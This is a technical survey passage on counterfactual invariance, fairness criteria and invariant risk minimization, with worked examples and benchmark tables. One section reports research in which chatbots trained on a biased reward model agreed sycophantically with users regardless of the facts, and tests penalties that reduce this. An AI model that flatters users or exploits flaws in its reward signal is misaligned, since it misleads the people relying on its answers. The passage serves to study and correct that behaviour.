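To test this, Anthis and Veitch added an invented protected attribute to a dataset on income and introduced each kind of bias in turn. They trained an ordinary predictor on the input and the attribute, then computed its output for each person as if they belonged to each group, and averaged the outputs, weighted by group size. If the ordinary predictor gives someone 0.8 as a member of one group and 0.6 as a member of the other, and the groups are equally large, the new prediction is 0.7. The new predictor is counterfactually fair if the association is purely spurious, because the ordinary predictor then uses only the group and the part of the input that the group doesn't affect, and averaging removes the dependence on the group. The table shows how far the new predictor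 was from satisfying each criterion, with 0 meaning that it did so exactly.

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the inputs | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the predictor came close to satisfying the criterion the theory predicts and clearly violated the other two. The experiment confirms the derivation on data that Anthis and Veitch designed to fit it. It doesn't show whether real court records or bank files fit one of these graphs.

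Anthis and Veitch go further than the original theorem and claim that, in these settings, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies the matching criterion. Their claim relies on faithfulness, the assumption that no causal effects happen to cancel out. The two-coin example violates this assumption because turning over one coin always reverses the outcome but leaves the outcome's overall frequency at one half.

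The correspondence helps settle an argument about whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to the simpler criteria. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. Silva (2024) replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that demographic parity concerns observed frequencies, while counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to an individual. He argued that for any predictor with demographic parity, one can construct a causal model that explains the data and in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

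Rosenblatt and Witter's first claim is true in some settings. *Counterfactual Fairness* gives conditions under which demographic parity follows, for example when the protected attribute and the input together determine all the background variables that the predictor uses. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the implication for a model of university admissions without confounding. But the claim isn't true in general. The predictor that output 1 for 66% of one group and 34% of the other used only the Z-free part of the input, so it was counterfactually fair but didn't have demographic parity.

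Counterfactuals are also harder to define for protected attributes than for suffixes or adjectives. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant, and ask what it would mean for him to have been White. He might have had White parents, or his parents might have had White parents themselves, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Each version gives a different X(z), so a predictor can be counterfactually fair under one version and not under another. Anthis and Veitch don't try to resolve this.

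### Graphs that the theorem leaves out

Veitch and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it covers only a small number of causal structures. The graphs allow Z and the Z-free part to be associated only through Y. In practice, the two may also have a common cause, and then the method discards more information than it needs to.

Their own example of book and clothing reviews illustrates the problem. Suppose again that 80% of book reviews and 40% of clothing reviews are positive, and that the shop has equal numbers of each. A predictor that recognises book reviews from words such as "chapter" is counterfactually invariant to mood, since a gloomier reviewer would still be reviewing a book. But books account for 67% of the positive reviews and only 25% of the negative ones, so the predictor's output is not independent of mood. The product type influences the topic, the mood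 and the votes, and the graph has no arrow for this. The marginal penalty would discourage the model from using the topic, even though mood does not affect the topic.

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) extends the anti-causal case to nuisances that are effects of the label. For example, an X-ray of a collapsed lung may show a drain that doctors inserted to treat it, and a classifier that looks for the drain would miss untreated patients. The path from the drain to the relevant part of the image runs back through the disease, so holding the label fixed blocks it, just as it does with confounding or selection. Kavak and colleagues conclude that we don't need to distinguish these kinds of bias in anti-causal data. The predictions should be independent of all the nuisance variables together, given the label.

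They prove that this independence is enough for what they call causal stability. This is consistent with the finding that the signatures are insufficient for counterfactual invariance, because causal stability concerns the probabilities of different predictions and doesn't require every individual prediction to stay the same. The proof assumes that the dataset records every relevant nuisance and that each of its values occurs with each label. For example, if the data contained no photographs of waterbirds on land, no penalty could separate the bird from the water.

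Kavak and colleagues also replace MMD, which compares separate groups, with a measure of dependence that works for continuous quantities such as age or the angle of the light. The obvious way to calculate this measure for a batch of n examples needs memory proportional to n³, which they reduce to n². For a batch of 1,000, this means storing about a million numbers instead of a billion.

Kavak and colleagues used position as the nuisance in one of their tests. A network had to judge whether a simple shape was large or small, and the shape's horizontal and vertical positions were both misleading clues in the training pictures. The researchers could generate the true counterfactual pictures by moving the shape. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to both coordinates, while one trained with a penalty on both was almost insensitive to either. When the penalty covered only the horizontal position,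 sensitivity to both coordinates fell substantially but didn't disappear.

### From labels to written answers

Veitch and colleagues also noted that their method doesn't extend in an obvious way to tasks such as question answering, where the output is more than a single label. Chatbot developers face this problem, but they also train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score according to how much people would like it. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores.

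Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the two penalties to reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. One nuisance was the length of an answer, which suits a method that doesn't need counterfactual examples, because it is hard to say what a 100-word answer would have been at 50 words. They grouped the answers by length and added up the MMD for every pair of groups.

They also tested for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. They took pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. They then trained chatbots with different reward models and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers were sycophantic for 92.7% of questions. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

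The graph predicts that ranking. The experimenters chose where to put the phrase after they knew which answer was preferred. The phrase is therefore independent of the rest of the answer given the label, so the conditional penalty is the right one.

Wang and colleagues tried both penalties throughout instead of choosing one from the graph in this way, and their other results were mixed. In a test on film reviews, they removed the positive reviews that did not deal with a particular topic, such as the music, so that the topic became a misleading clue. On reviews that mentioned the topic, accuracy averaged 74% with an ordinary reward model, 88% with the marginal penalty and 58% with the conditional one, although the conditional penalty left the least bias. In a test of discrimination by age, race and gender, the marginal penalty gave the better overall score. Real preference data may combine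 several causal structures, in which case neither penalty would be exactly right.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, return to explicit counterfactual pairs for the chatbot's own answers. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of a person mentioned. They require the two answers to have similar conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone, but not to match word for word, since names and pronouns should differ. They use a reward model's scores as a rough measure of this similarity.

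The reward model's scores also depended on the nuisance, since the same answer scored higher when the prompt described a white person or a man. Demir and colleagues therefore compare answers under a single prompt. They rewrite the answers about a man so that they refer to a woman, score them under the woman's prompt together with the answers originally written about her, and train the chatbot to make the average scores equal. They do the reverse under the man's prompt. They report that this reduced the differences between groups while preserving the overall quality of the answers, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had increased the differences.

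Explicit pairs avoid having to infer anything from a causal graph, but they limit the method to changes that someone can write down. Swapping "he" for "she" in a prompt doesn't produce the prompt that a different person would have written. Equal average scores are also a weaker requirement than equal content, because different pieces of advice can earn the same score.

Demir and colleagues apply the training only to pairs where race or gender doesn't change what a correct answer should contain. For some questions it does, as when a patient's sex affects which diagnoses are likely. They worked with domain experts on a policy for labelling the pairs, because neither the prompts nor a causal graph determines which differences ought to matter.

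## The case for invariance across environments

The approaches so far require someone to specify what the model should ignore, either as a list of transformations or as an attribute that the dataset records, but often nobody knows in advance which features will be misleading. Another approach is to collect data from several environments, such as different hospitals, countries or years, and rely on features that relate to the label in the same way in all of them.

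*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country and 90% of those photographed in another are on green pasture. A classifier trained on the combined photographs can still use green as a clue. But the link between green and cows differs between the two countries, while a cow's shape is the same in both, which is a reason to distrust green even if nobody suspected beforehand that the background could mislead the classifier.

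Researchers often destroy this evidence by shuffling their data. The digits in MNIST, a standard handwriting dataset, came from different writers working under different conditions, but its creators mixed the writers to make the training and test sets alike. To use the environments, researchers only need to record where each example came from. They don't need to name or measure the nuisance, or draw a complete causal graph.

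### Searching for the causes of the label

A variable's distribution given all its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change, provided that nothing interferes with the variable itself. This may no longer be true if we leave out one of the causes. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this property into a method called invariant causal prediction. The method goes through the possible sets of predictors, keeps those whose relation to the target is the same in every environment, and reports only the variables that appear in every set it kept.

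In the exam example, suppose that homework follows its usual pattern in one school, where students in the after-school programme do more of it, and that a second school assigns homework at random with the same spread. We want to find the causes of the exam score. The table gives the change in the predicted score for each extra unit of a predictor.

| Predictors used | First school | Second school |
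|---|---|---|
| Homework only | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Programme time only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.7 for programme time, 0.4 for homework | 0.7 for programme time, 0.4 for homework |

Only the two variables together give the same rule in both schools. Using no predictors also fails, because scores vary less in the second school. The method therefore reports both variables as causes. This doesn't require knowing that the second school had changed how it assigns homework.

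If the two schools were identical, every set of predictors would pass, including the empty set. No variable belongs to all of those sets, so the method would report no causes. Peters and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the method avoids false discoveries when the environments are too similar to be informative.

The method is hard to apply to images because it needs variables that could plausibly be causes, and a single pixel is not a plausible cause. The number of possible sets of variables also doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million sets. In its basic form, the method also requires the noise in the target to have the same distribution in every environment.

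### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, learns the variables instead of choosing among given ones. It looks for a representation Φ such that the same classifier w, applied to the output of Φ, is the best possible one in every training environment. If R_e is the average error in environment e, the objective is to

minimise the sum of R_e(w ∘ Φ) over all training environments,

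subject to w being a classifier that minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) in each environment separately.

This is difficult to compute, because checking the condition means finding the best classifier for every environment each time Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let Φ produce the prediction itself and fix w at the number 1. If multiplying all the predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the error in some environment, then 1 is not the best choice there. The practical version minimises

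the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²,

where the slope is the rate at which the error changes with w.

One of their examples has a cause X₁, a target Y and an effect X₂. We can think of X₁ as the weather, Y as the number of ice creams sold and X₂ as the number of wrappers in the bins, each measured relative to its average.

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

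The variance of X₁ is also σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Predicting sales from wrappers (Φ = X₂) gives an average squared error of 1 in both environments, while predicting them from the weather (Φ = X₁) gives errors of 10 and 20. A model trained in the ordinary way would therefore rely mostly on wrappers, and its predictions would be useless on a day when someone emptied the bins early.

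The best multiplier for the wrapper count is 20/21 in the first environment and 40/41 in the second. At w = 1 the slope is 2 in both, so the penalty is λ × (4 + 4). For the weather, the best multiplier is exactly 1 in both environments and the penalty is zero. The totals are 2 + 8λ for wrappers and 30 for the weather, so the weather has the lower total if λ is above 3.5. Scaling the wrapper count down a little reduces its penalty, so λ must be larger to rule out the scaled versions too. Invariant causal prediction would not have found the weather here, because the noise in sales differs between the environments.

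### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured digits, in a task now known as Colored MNIST. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then reversed a random quarter of the labels. Predictions based on the digit alone can therefore be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the final label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

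Colour is thus a better clue than shape in both training environments, but it is badly misleading in the test environment. The two clues differ in how stable they are across the training environments. A red digit has the label 1 in 80% of cases in one and 90% in the other, while shape is right in 75% of cases in both. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
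|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible model that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM removed most of the dependence on colour without anyone identifying colour as the problem. Its accuracy was still six points below that of a network without access to colour, so a designer who knows the nuisance does better to remove it directly. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly describe IRM as a way to discover unknown invariances, in contrast to the known ones that designers build in with convolution or data augmentation.

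### Too few environments

With two colours there is only one misleading feature, and two environments are enough to expose it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses cases with more than one misleading feature. In its model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the averages and spread of others vary with the environment. If everything is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more training environments than varying features. Otherwise, some representation that uses the varying features meets IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

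A classifier can satisfy the invariance condition of invariant risk minimization (IRM) in the training environments and still fail in a new one. Suppose that the greenness and brightness of a photograph's background each have a noise variance of 1. For cows, they average 2 and 1 in the first country and 1 and 2 in the second. For camels, the averages are the negatives of these. Each feature relates to the label differently in the two countries, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both, with the same spread. A classifier that uses only the sum therefore satisfies IRM's condition, and it is right for 98% of photographs in either country. In a third country, where cows average −1 and −2, it is wrong for 98%.

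Training on another country where both features average 2 for cows would reveal the problem, since the sum would average 4 there. But photographs have many features that vary with their surroundings, and few datasets come from that many environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had already acknowledged that the number of environments their theorem required was pessimistic. They hoped that stricter versions of the condition, which allow more flexible classifiers than linear ones, would need fewer. Those versions wouldn't help in this example, because the sum has the same distribution for each label in both original countries.

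The objection to nonlinear representations is more serious, because adding environments doesn't necessarily help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that uses only the stable features for inputs close to those in the training environments, and all the features everywhere else. It differs from a truly invariant representation on very few training inputs (at most one in 70 billion, with 200 varying features and one choice of what counts as close), so the penalty is close to zero. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every input falls outside that region, and the model behaves like one from ordinary training. If the misleading associations are also strongly reversed there, it is wrong almost every time. The same construction also works against several alternatives to IRM, including methods that penalise differences in error between environments.

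This theorem proves that IRM's objective permits such a representation, but not that training would find it. The network trained on Colored MNIST was nonlinear, and it kept most of its accuracy when the association with colour was reversed, but Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that they had no guarantee for nonlinear representations. A good result therefore depends partly on which of many nearly equal solutions training reaches.

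### Groups inferred from the data

Many datasets don't record where their examples came from. Some methods therefore divide the data into groups and treat these as environments. One of them, EIIL, starts with a reference model that relies on the misleading features. It then splits the examples into a majority, where those features point to the right label, and a minority, where they don't. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two criteria that such groups must meet.

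First, every misleading feature must relate to the label differently in different groups. Suppose that the background of a photograph matches the label in 90% of cases and the lighting in 70%, and that the two are independent given the label. A reference model that uses both will predict the label from the background whenever the two features indicate different labels. The background therefore matches the label in all of the majority and none of the minority, so an invariant method will reject it. But the lighting matches the label in 70% of both groups, so the method treats it as stable and keeps it.

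The second criterion is that the labels must occur in the same proportions in every group. Chen and colleagues applied EIIL's procedure to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs whose labels describe how the second sentence relates to the first. The ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in the first group and 0.17 in the second. A pair whose meaning fits both labels equally well would therefore have a 74% chance of having the first label in the first group and a 15% chance in the second. Even a representation based only on meaning would then fail the invariance condition.

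Colored MNIST meets both criteria because it has one misleading feature, two colours and balanced labels, so success there is little evidence that a method will work on richer data. Chen and colleagues propose a method that forms groups within which the reference model's prediction is independent of the label, then reweights the examples to balance the labels. They report that it generalises better than EIIL on both images and text. It still requires a reference model that captures the misleading associations, so someone has to know roughly what they are, and much of the original advantage of not having to name the nuisance is lost.

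### Two populations or two versions of one case

Testing invariance across environments means comparing populations, whereas counterfactual invariance concerns two versions of the same case. Peters and colleagues observe each individual in only one environment, so their data can't show how that individual's noise would have differed in another. They point out that their method doesn't need this information, but counterfactual questions do. In the exam example, comparing schools can recover the equation for scores, but it can't test the assumption about Joe's noise that his counterfactual score depends on.

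Veitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with product reviews from several websites. Z is the score a reviewer gives, and the website is the environment. A program that judges the quality of a review might need to ignore the score, but it shouldn't be counterfactually invariant to the website. If one website asks for more detail, the same shopper might write a better review there, and the program should rate it higher. The relationship between the text and its quality should be the same on every website.

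A model can satisfy IRM's condition without being counterfactually invariant, and vice versa. If cheerful reviews were more likely to be helpful by the same amount on every website in the data, IRM would not remove the model's dependence on mood, and the model would not be counterfactually invariant to it. Conversely, a representation that records only the shape of the ambiguous stroke, which could be a 1 or a 7, is counterfactually invariant to the stroke's colour but fails IRM's condition. The stroke is more likely to be a 7 where 7s are more common, so the best classifier differs between environments with different mixes of digits.

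Veitch and colleagues need data from only one environment, but Z must be recorded, while IRM needs several environments but no record of Z. In anti-causal data where the environment changes only the hidden common cause of Z and Y, an invariant predictor is independent of the environment given the label. This has the same form as the independence signature for Z, but Veitch and colleagues call the match essentially a coincidence because Z and the environment play different roles.

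### When the label causes the input

Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments to change the inputs in almost any way, provided that the average label given its direct causes stays the same. For example, someone could set the wrapper count to a million. A predictor that works under all such changes can use only the direct causes of the label. In anti-causal data, the input contains effects of the label and none of its causes, so such a predictor must ignore the input.

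Veitch and colleagues can treat anti-causal data because they consider fewer kinds of change across environments. The strength of confounding or selection may vary, but the label still affects the input in the same way. For handwritten digits, the mix of colours may change, but someone who intends to write a 7 still makes the same kinds of stroke. This restriction is reasonable for many tasks, although it excludes changes in handwriting style.

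The causal direction of a task can be unclear. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue in which one student argues that most image classification is causal, because people produce the labels by looking at the pictures. The other replies that an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy is different, since nobody derived that label from the X-ray.

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, combine the restriction to anti-causal changes with data from several environments. They don't observe Z or know what it is, and they assume that only the distribution of the hidden common cause differs between environments. Their method, ACTIR, learns two functions of the input. The first, g, should depend only on the Z-free part, and the second, h, only on the rest. The prediction in environment e is

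g(X) + M_e h(X),

where the weights M_e can differ between environments but g and h can't. If each function depends on the intended part, the causal graph implies that g(X) and h(X) are independent given the label. This can be tested without recording Z. ACTIR penalises violations of a simpler condition, that the covariance of the two within each label averages to zero. As with the other signatures, meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the functions use the right parts.

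Keeping h is useful because a misleading feature can still be informative once we know how it behaves in a new environment. In a synthetic test, a stable feature matched the label 75% of the time. An unstable feature matched it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. IRM and ACTIR both reached about 75% accuracy. After ten labelled examples from the test environment, ACTIR reached 89% by using the unstable feature in reverse, while IRM stayed at 74%.

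### Results on real data

Jiang and Veitch also compared the methods on medical images and photographs. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, and the model has to detect tumours in images from a hospital it hasn't seen. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS contains four collections of photographs. The table gives accuracy in unseen environments before any adaptation. For PACS and VLCS, this is the average over the four possible test sets.

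| Data | Ordinary training | IRM | ACTIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 28.2% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 70.8% | 71.6% | 77.7% |
| PACS | 78.0% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| VLCS | 75.6% | 75.6% | 76.5% |

IRM's large advantage on coloured digits disappears on the real images. Across the nine real test sets, its accuracy was always within 1.1 points of ordinary training's. ACTIR did better on average, but the gains on PACS and VLCS were small. On sketches it scored 62.1%, compared with 65.4% for ordinary training. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the training environments were not diverse enough, since all three contained colour and sketches don't. The result on coloured digits also somewhat overstates the advantage of methods that seek invariance, because the team chose the training settings using a validation environment in which the colours were already mostly reversed, and such data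 would not normally be available.

Researchers had not overcome this problem by 2025. In *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) cite benchmark comparisons from 2021 and 2024 in which methods such as IRM often did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that real data may not meet the strong assumptions these methods need. This weakens the claim that a few environments are enough to find stable relations, but it doesn't refute the principle of relying on them.

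Bai and colleagues propose adding a small number of matched pairs to ordinary training, such as X-rays of the same patient from two machines. The model must give both members of a pair the same prediction. For a linear model, this prevents the prediction from depending on the direction in which the two inputs differ, so each pair can ideally remove one misleading feature. They prove that true counterfactual pairs have this effect if the change doesn't affect the label or any of its causes, and they give an error bound for imperfect pairs in linear models. They also report better robustness on real benchmarks from using this method to train a linear classifier on top of an existing network.

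This brings the environment approach back to comparing two versions of one case. The comparison requires some knowledge, though less than a list of symmetries or a causal graph does. Laboratory staff can photograph the same specimen under two microscopes without knowing how the images will differ, but they need to know that the choice of microscope should not affect the diagnosis.

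## Whether data can show that a predictor is counterfactually invariant

Researchers cannot observe the text that a reviewer would have written in another mood, so they test for the independence signatures instead. The theorem of Veitch and colleagues shows only that invariance implies the signature. Fawkes and Evans studied the converse and concluded that a predictor can have the signature and still be far from invariant.

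### A prediction that always changes

Their example with two coins also works for a predictor. Suppose half of all reviewers are straightforward and half are sarcastic. A straightforward reviewer writes a positive text about a product they like and a negative text about one they dislike, while a sarcastic reviewer does the opposite. A program outputs 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one.

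| Reviewer | Output if they like the product | Output if they dislike it |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 1 | 0 |
| Sarcastic | 0 | 1 |

This pattern is an exclusive or. The program outputs 1 if the reviewer likes the product or is sarcastic, but not both. Let Z be the reviewer's opinion. The program outputs 1 for half of the people who like their product and half of the people who dislike it, so its output is independent of Z. But each row of the table contains both a 1 and a 0, so reversing any reviewer's opinion would change the output, and the probability that it stays the same is zero.

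A dataset that recorded who was sarcastic would reveal the problem, because the output depends on Z within each row. Sarcasm is part of the noise here, which an ordinary dataset doesn't record.

### One dataset, any degree of invariance

Fawkes and Evans then consider a model with only two variables, Z and the prediction, each either 0 or 1. Z may influence the prediction, and nothing influences both. Once we fix the noise for a particular case, the prediction can respond to Z in only four ways. Suppose the prediction is 1 in half of the cases with Z = 0 and half of the cases with Z = 1. The table gives three mixtures of responses that would each produce these frequencies.

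| How the prediction responds to Z | Mixture A | Mixture B | Mixture C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Always 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Same as Z | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Opposite of Z | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Cases where changing Z leaves the prediction the same | 100% | 50% | 0% |

In general, if λ is the share of cases where the prediction is always 0, then the share where it is always 1 must also be λ, and the other two shares must each be ½ − λ. The probability that the prediction stays the same is 2λ, which can be anything from 0 to 1 because λ can be anything from 0 to ½. Every value of λ implies the same distribution of data, so a larger sample wouldn't help. A randomised experiment wouldn't help either, because it would produce the same two frequencies.

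In this unconfounded model, if the prediction were 1 in 70% of cases with Z = 1 and 60% of cases with Z = 0, changing Z would have to change the prediction in at least 10% of cases. Any such difference between the groups disproves invariance and gives a minimum for the share of cases in which the prediction depends on Z.

Lopsided frequencies also limit how much a classifier's output can depend on Z. If it flags 10% of patients whichever value Z has, changing Z can alter its output for at most 20% of patients: 10% who would lose a flag and 10% who would gain one. This limit comes from the rarity of flags, not from independence, and it is not very reassuring because it allows every flagged patient to lose the flag if Z changes.

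### What "almost all" means

Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences implies any bound on the probability that a 0-or-1 prediction stays the same. They do this by putting the two-variable model inside a larger one and generating every other variable independently. The larger model can then satisfy any number of independences, but the probability of invariance can still be anything from 0 to 1.

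Fawkes and Evans also prove that, for almost all discrete causal models, the only counterfactually invariant predictors are those that use only variables that Z doesn't affect. If Z affects every input, only constant predictors qualify, and these give everyone the same output. They point out that this could be a problem for counterfactual fairness, because many researchers believe that race or sex affects almost every variable in a typical dataset. A lender with such a dataset could be counterfactually fair only by treating all applicants alike.

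"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of models. We can describe a discrete causal model by listing the probability of every possible combination of responses, which makes each model a point in that space. Invariance requires some of these probabilities to be exactly zero. In the two-variable example it requires λ to be exactly ½, and a value chosen at random from a continuous range will almost never be exactly ½. The general proof uses the fact that a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero almost everywhere, so Fawkes and Evans need only one model in which a predictor isn't invariant to show that it isn't invariant in almost all of them.

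This result doesn't measure how far a predictor is from invariance. In the odd-or-even example, if Z added 3 to the number instead of 2 in one case in a million, the predictor would no longer be counterfactually invariant, but its output would change only in that one case. The result about bounds is a bigger problem in practice, because it allows large failures as well as tiny ones.

"Almost all" also gives no special weight to the regular processes that produce real data. On the five-by-five grid, a predictor can be invariant without being constant, even though the rod's position can affect every pixel. The largest row sum, for example, is the same wherever the rod is, because a shift moves all the pixels together and never deletes one. If each pixel could respond to a shift in any logically possible way, the largest row sum would not be invariant.

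The same is true outside images. Suppose that belonging to one group raises everyone's income by exactly 10,000 dollars. A lender who knows an applicant's group can subtract that amount from members' incomes and use the remainder, which the group doesn't affect. A model chosen at random would almost never have such an exact rule, but economists and physicists often assume rules of this kind.

Fawkes and Evans leave open which models outside the discrete case allow useful invariant predictors. Digital images are discrete, so it matters more whether the process that makes them follows exact rules. A researcher may know such rules from physics or from how the data arose, but can't infer them from the independences in the data.

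### Can we rule out coincidences?

One objection to the exclusive-or example is that it relies on a rare coincidence. If some reviewers were slightly more common than others, the two groups would no longer balance and the dependence would appear in the data. Anthis and Veitch exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that causal effects don't happen to cancel out. The usual justification is that exact cancellation occurs in almost none of all possible models, so those who assume faithfulness treat independence as too unlikely to be an accident. Fawkes and Evans make a similar argument, but they consider only the models in which the independence already holds, and almost none of those are invariant.

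Faithfulness is harder to justify when the predictor was trained with an independence penalty. Training adjusts the network's weights until the dependence between groups disappears, so a cancellation wouldn't be a coincidence. The network can lower the penalty by ignoring Z or by responding to Z in opposite ways in different cases.

In the suffix experiment of Veitch and colleagues, the network mostly learned to ignore Z, and the predicted label changed for as few as 1.4% of reviews. This is perhaps unsurprising, because to balance its errors while using Z, the network would have needed another feature of the text to determine which way the suffix counted. Ignoring Z may often be easier, but the team could confirm that the network had done so only because they had the counterfactual reviews. The signature is still worth testing, since Fawkes and Evans describe such independences as one of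 the only testable implications of counterfactual invariance.

### A weaker definition

Another response is to use a weaker condition. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) requires only that, among cases that share certain recorded facts, W, the distribution of predictions stays the same when Z changes. Fawkes and Evans call this kind of condition distributional counterfactual invariance. They call the stricter condition almost-sure counterfactual invariance, because it must hold in every case except a set with zero probability.

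The program that reads the tone of reviews is distributionally invariant but not counterfactually invariant. Let W be the type of product. Among people who review shoes, half would get an output of 1 if they all liked their shoes, and half would get a 1 if they all disliked them. But each person's output would differ between the two cases.

The two definitions coincide if the recorded facts include the actual value of Z and everything the model uses. For instance, reviewers who liked their shoes and wrote a positive text all get a 1, and would all get a 0 if they had disliked the shoes. The distributional definition is therefore easier to satisfy only if we compare cases in less detail than the model does. That definition may be enough for a regulator who cares about approval rates, but a rejected applicant can't use it to learn whether their own decision would have been different.

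The weaker definition has the advantage that data can sometimes show that a predictor meets it. Quinzan and colleagues prove this under three assumptions: we know the causal graph; the dataset records a suitable set of variables, S, that accounts for any confounding; and, for each variable in W other than Z, the values of the variable and its causes determine its noise. Under these assumptions, if the prediction is independent of both Z and W given S, it is distributionally invariant for cases with the same W.

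The exam example meets the condition on noise. Each equation adds its noise term to the other terms, so only one value of each noise term was compatible with Joe's record. If the school had recorded only whether students passed, many noise values would have been compatible with a pass, and the condition would have failed.

Quinzan and colleagues called this assumption untestable and "admittedly strong", but argued that any method that guarantees counterfactual invariance from observational data needs a comparable one. In the version published in 2024, they add that the assumption holds in many commonly used models, including those with additive noise.

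The independence condition is also strict, since it applies to W as well as Z. If W and S together contain all of the model's inputs, the prediction can depend only on S. A larger W gives a guarantee about more narrowly defined groups, but leaves the model less information to use.

### Penalties for continuous nuisances

To enforce this independence during training, Quinzan and colleagues use the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) instead of MMD, which compares separate groups. For each value of S, HSCIC compares the joint distribution of the prediction and the other variables with the distribution they would have if they were independent. With a suitable measure of similarity, it is zero only if the independence holds exactly. It works for continuous variables, categorical variables and mixtures of the two.

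HSCIC takes a lot of computation because it requires three regressions, two of which have to run again for every batch of training examples. A batch may also contain too few examples with similar labels for these regressions to be accurate. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka et al., 2022) proposes CIRCE, a penalty that takes less computation, for the case where the representation should be independent of Z given the label Y. CIRCE needs only one regression, which can run before training starts.

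CIRCE removes from Z whatever the label predicts about it. Suppose that half of all labels are 1, and that Z is 1 in 70% of cases with Y = 1 and 30% of cases with Y = 0. We subtract Z's expected value given the label, which is 0.7 when Y = 1 and 0.3 when Y = 0. When Y = 1, this leaves 0.3 if Z is 1 and −0.7 if Z is 0. When Y = 0, it leaves 0.7 if Z is 1 and −0.3 if Z is 0.

A representation that equals Y has a covariance of 0.10 with Z but 0 with the remainder, so it should receive no penalty, because it contains no information about Z beyond what the label implies. A representation that equals Z has a covariance of 0.21 with the remainder, so it is penalized. The full method repeats this calculation for a large family of functions of Z and Y, because a single covariance can miss more complicated dependence. The remainders don't depend on the network, so they stay the same throughout training.

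Pogodin and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones, including HSCIC. But a better measure of independence doesn't resolve Fawkes and Evans's objection, because an exclusive-or predictor can be exactly independent of Z without being counterfactually invariant, and it would still pass the test.

### Calculating the counterfactual input

If researchers know exactly how Z acts on the input, they can produce X(z') for each case, run the model on both versions and count how often its output changes, without inferring anything from groups. Veitch and colleagues did this when they swapped the suffixes. The method also works when the nuisance is a known shift or rotation, if researchers also know at which step it acts. For the rod, this means shifting the picture before rotating it.

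A researcher who knows the complete causal model can compute counterfactual inputs with the same three steps that gave Joe's score of 1.9. If an input is compatible with several values of the noise, these steps give several possible counterfactual inputs with different probabilities, and a counterfactually invariant predictor must give the same output for all of them.

Even if we know the distribution of the data perfectly, we may not be able to work out a counterfactual without the causal model. Suppose A and B are normally distributed with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that someone has A = 1 and B = 1. We want to know what B would have been if A had been 2. The data fit equally well with a model in which A causes B and one in which B causes A. If A causes B through B = 0.5 × A + noise, this person's noise is 0.5 and B would have been 1.5. If B causes A, changing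 A has no effect on B, so B would still have been 1.

Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, deal with this problem by reporting the uncertainty. They prove that the individual's outcome has a single value if the dataset records every variable, each equation adds independent noise, and we know the causal graph. When several graphs fit, their method gives each answer a probability that reflects how plausible its graph is. If the two graphs in the example were equally plausible, the method should ideally give the answers 1.5 and 1 a probability of one half each.

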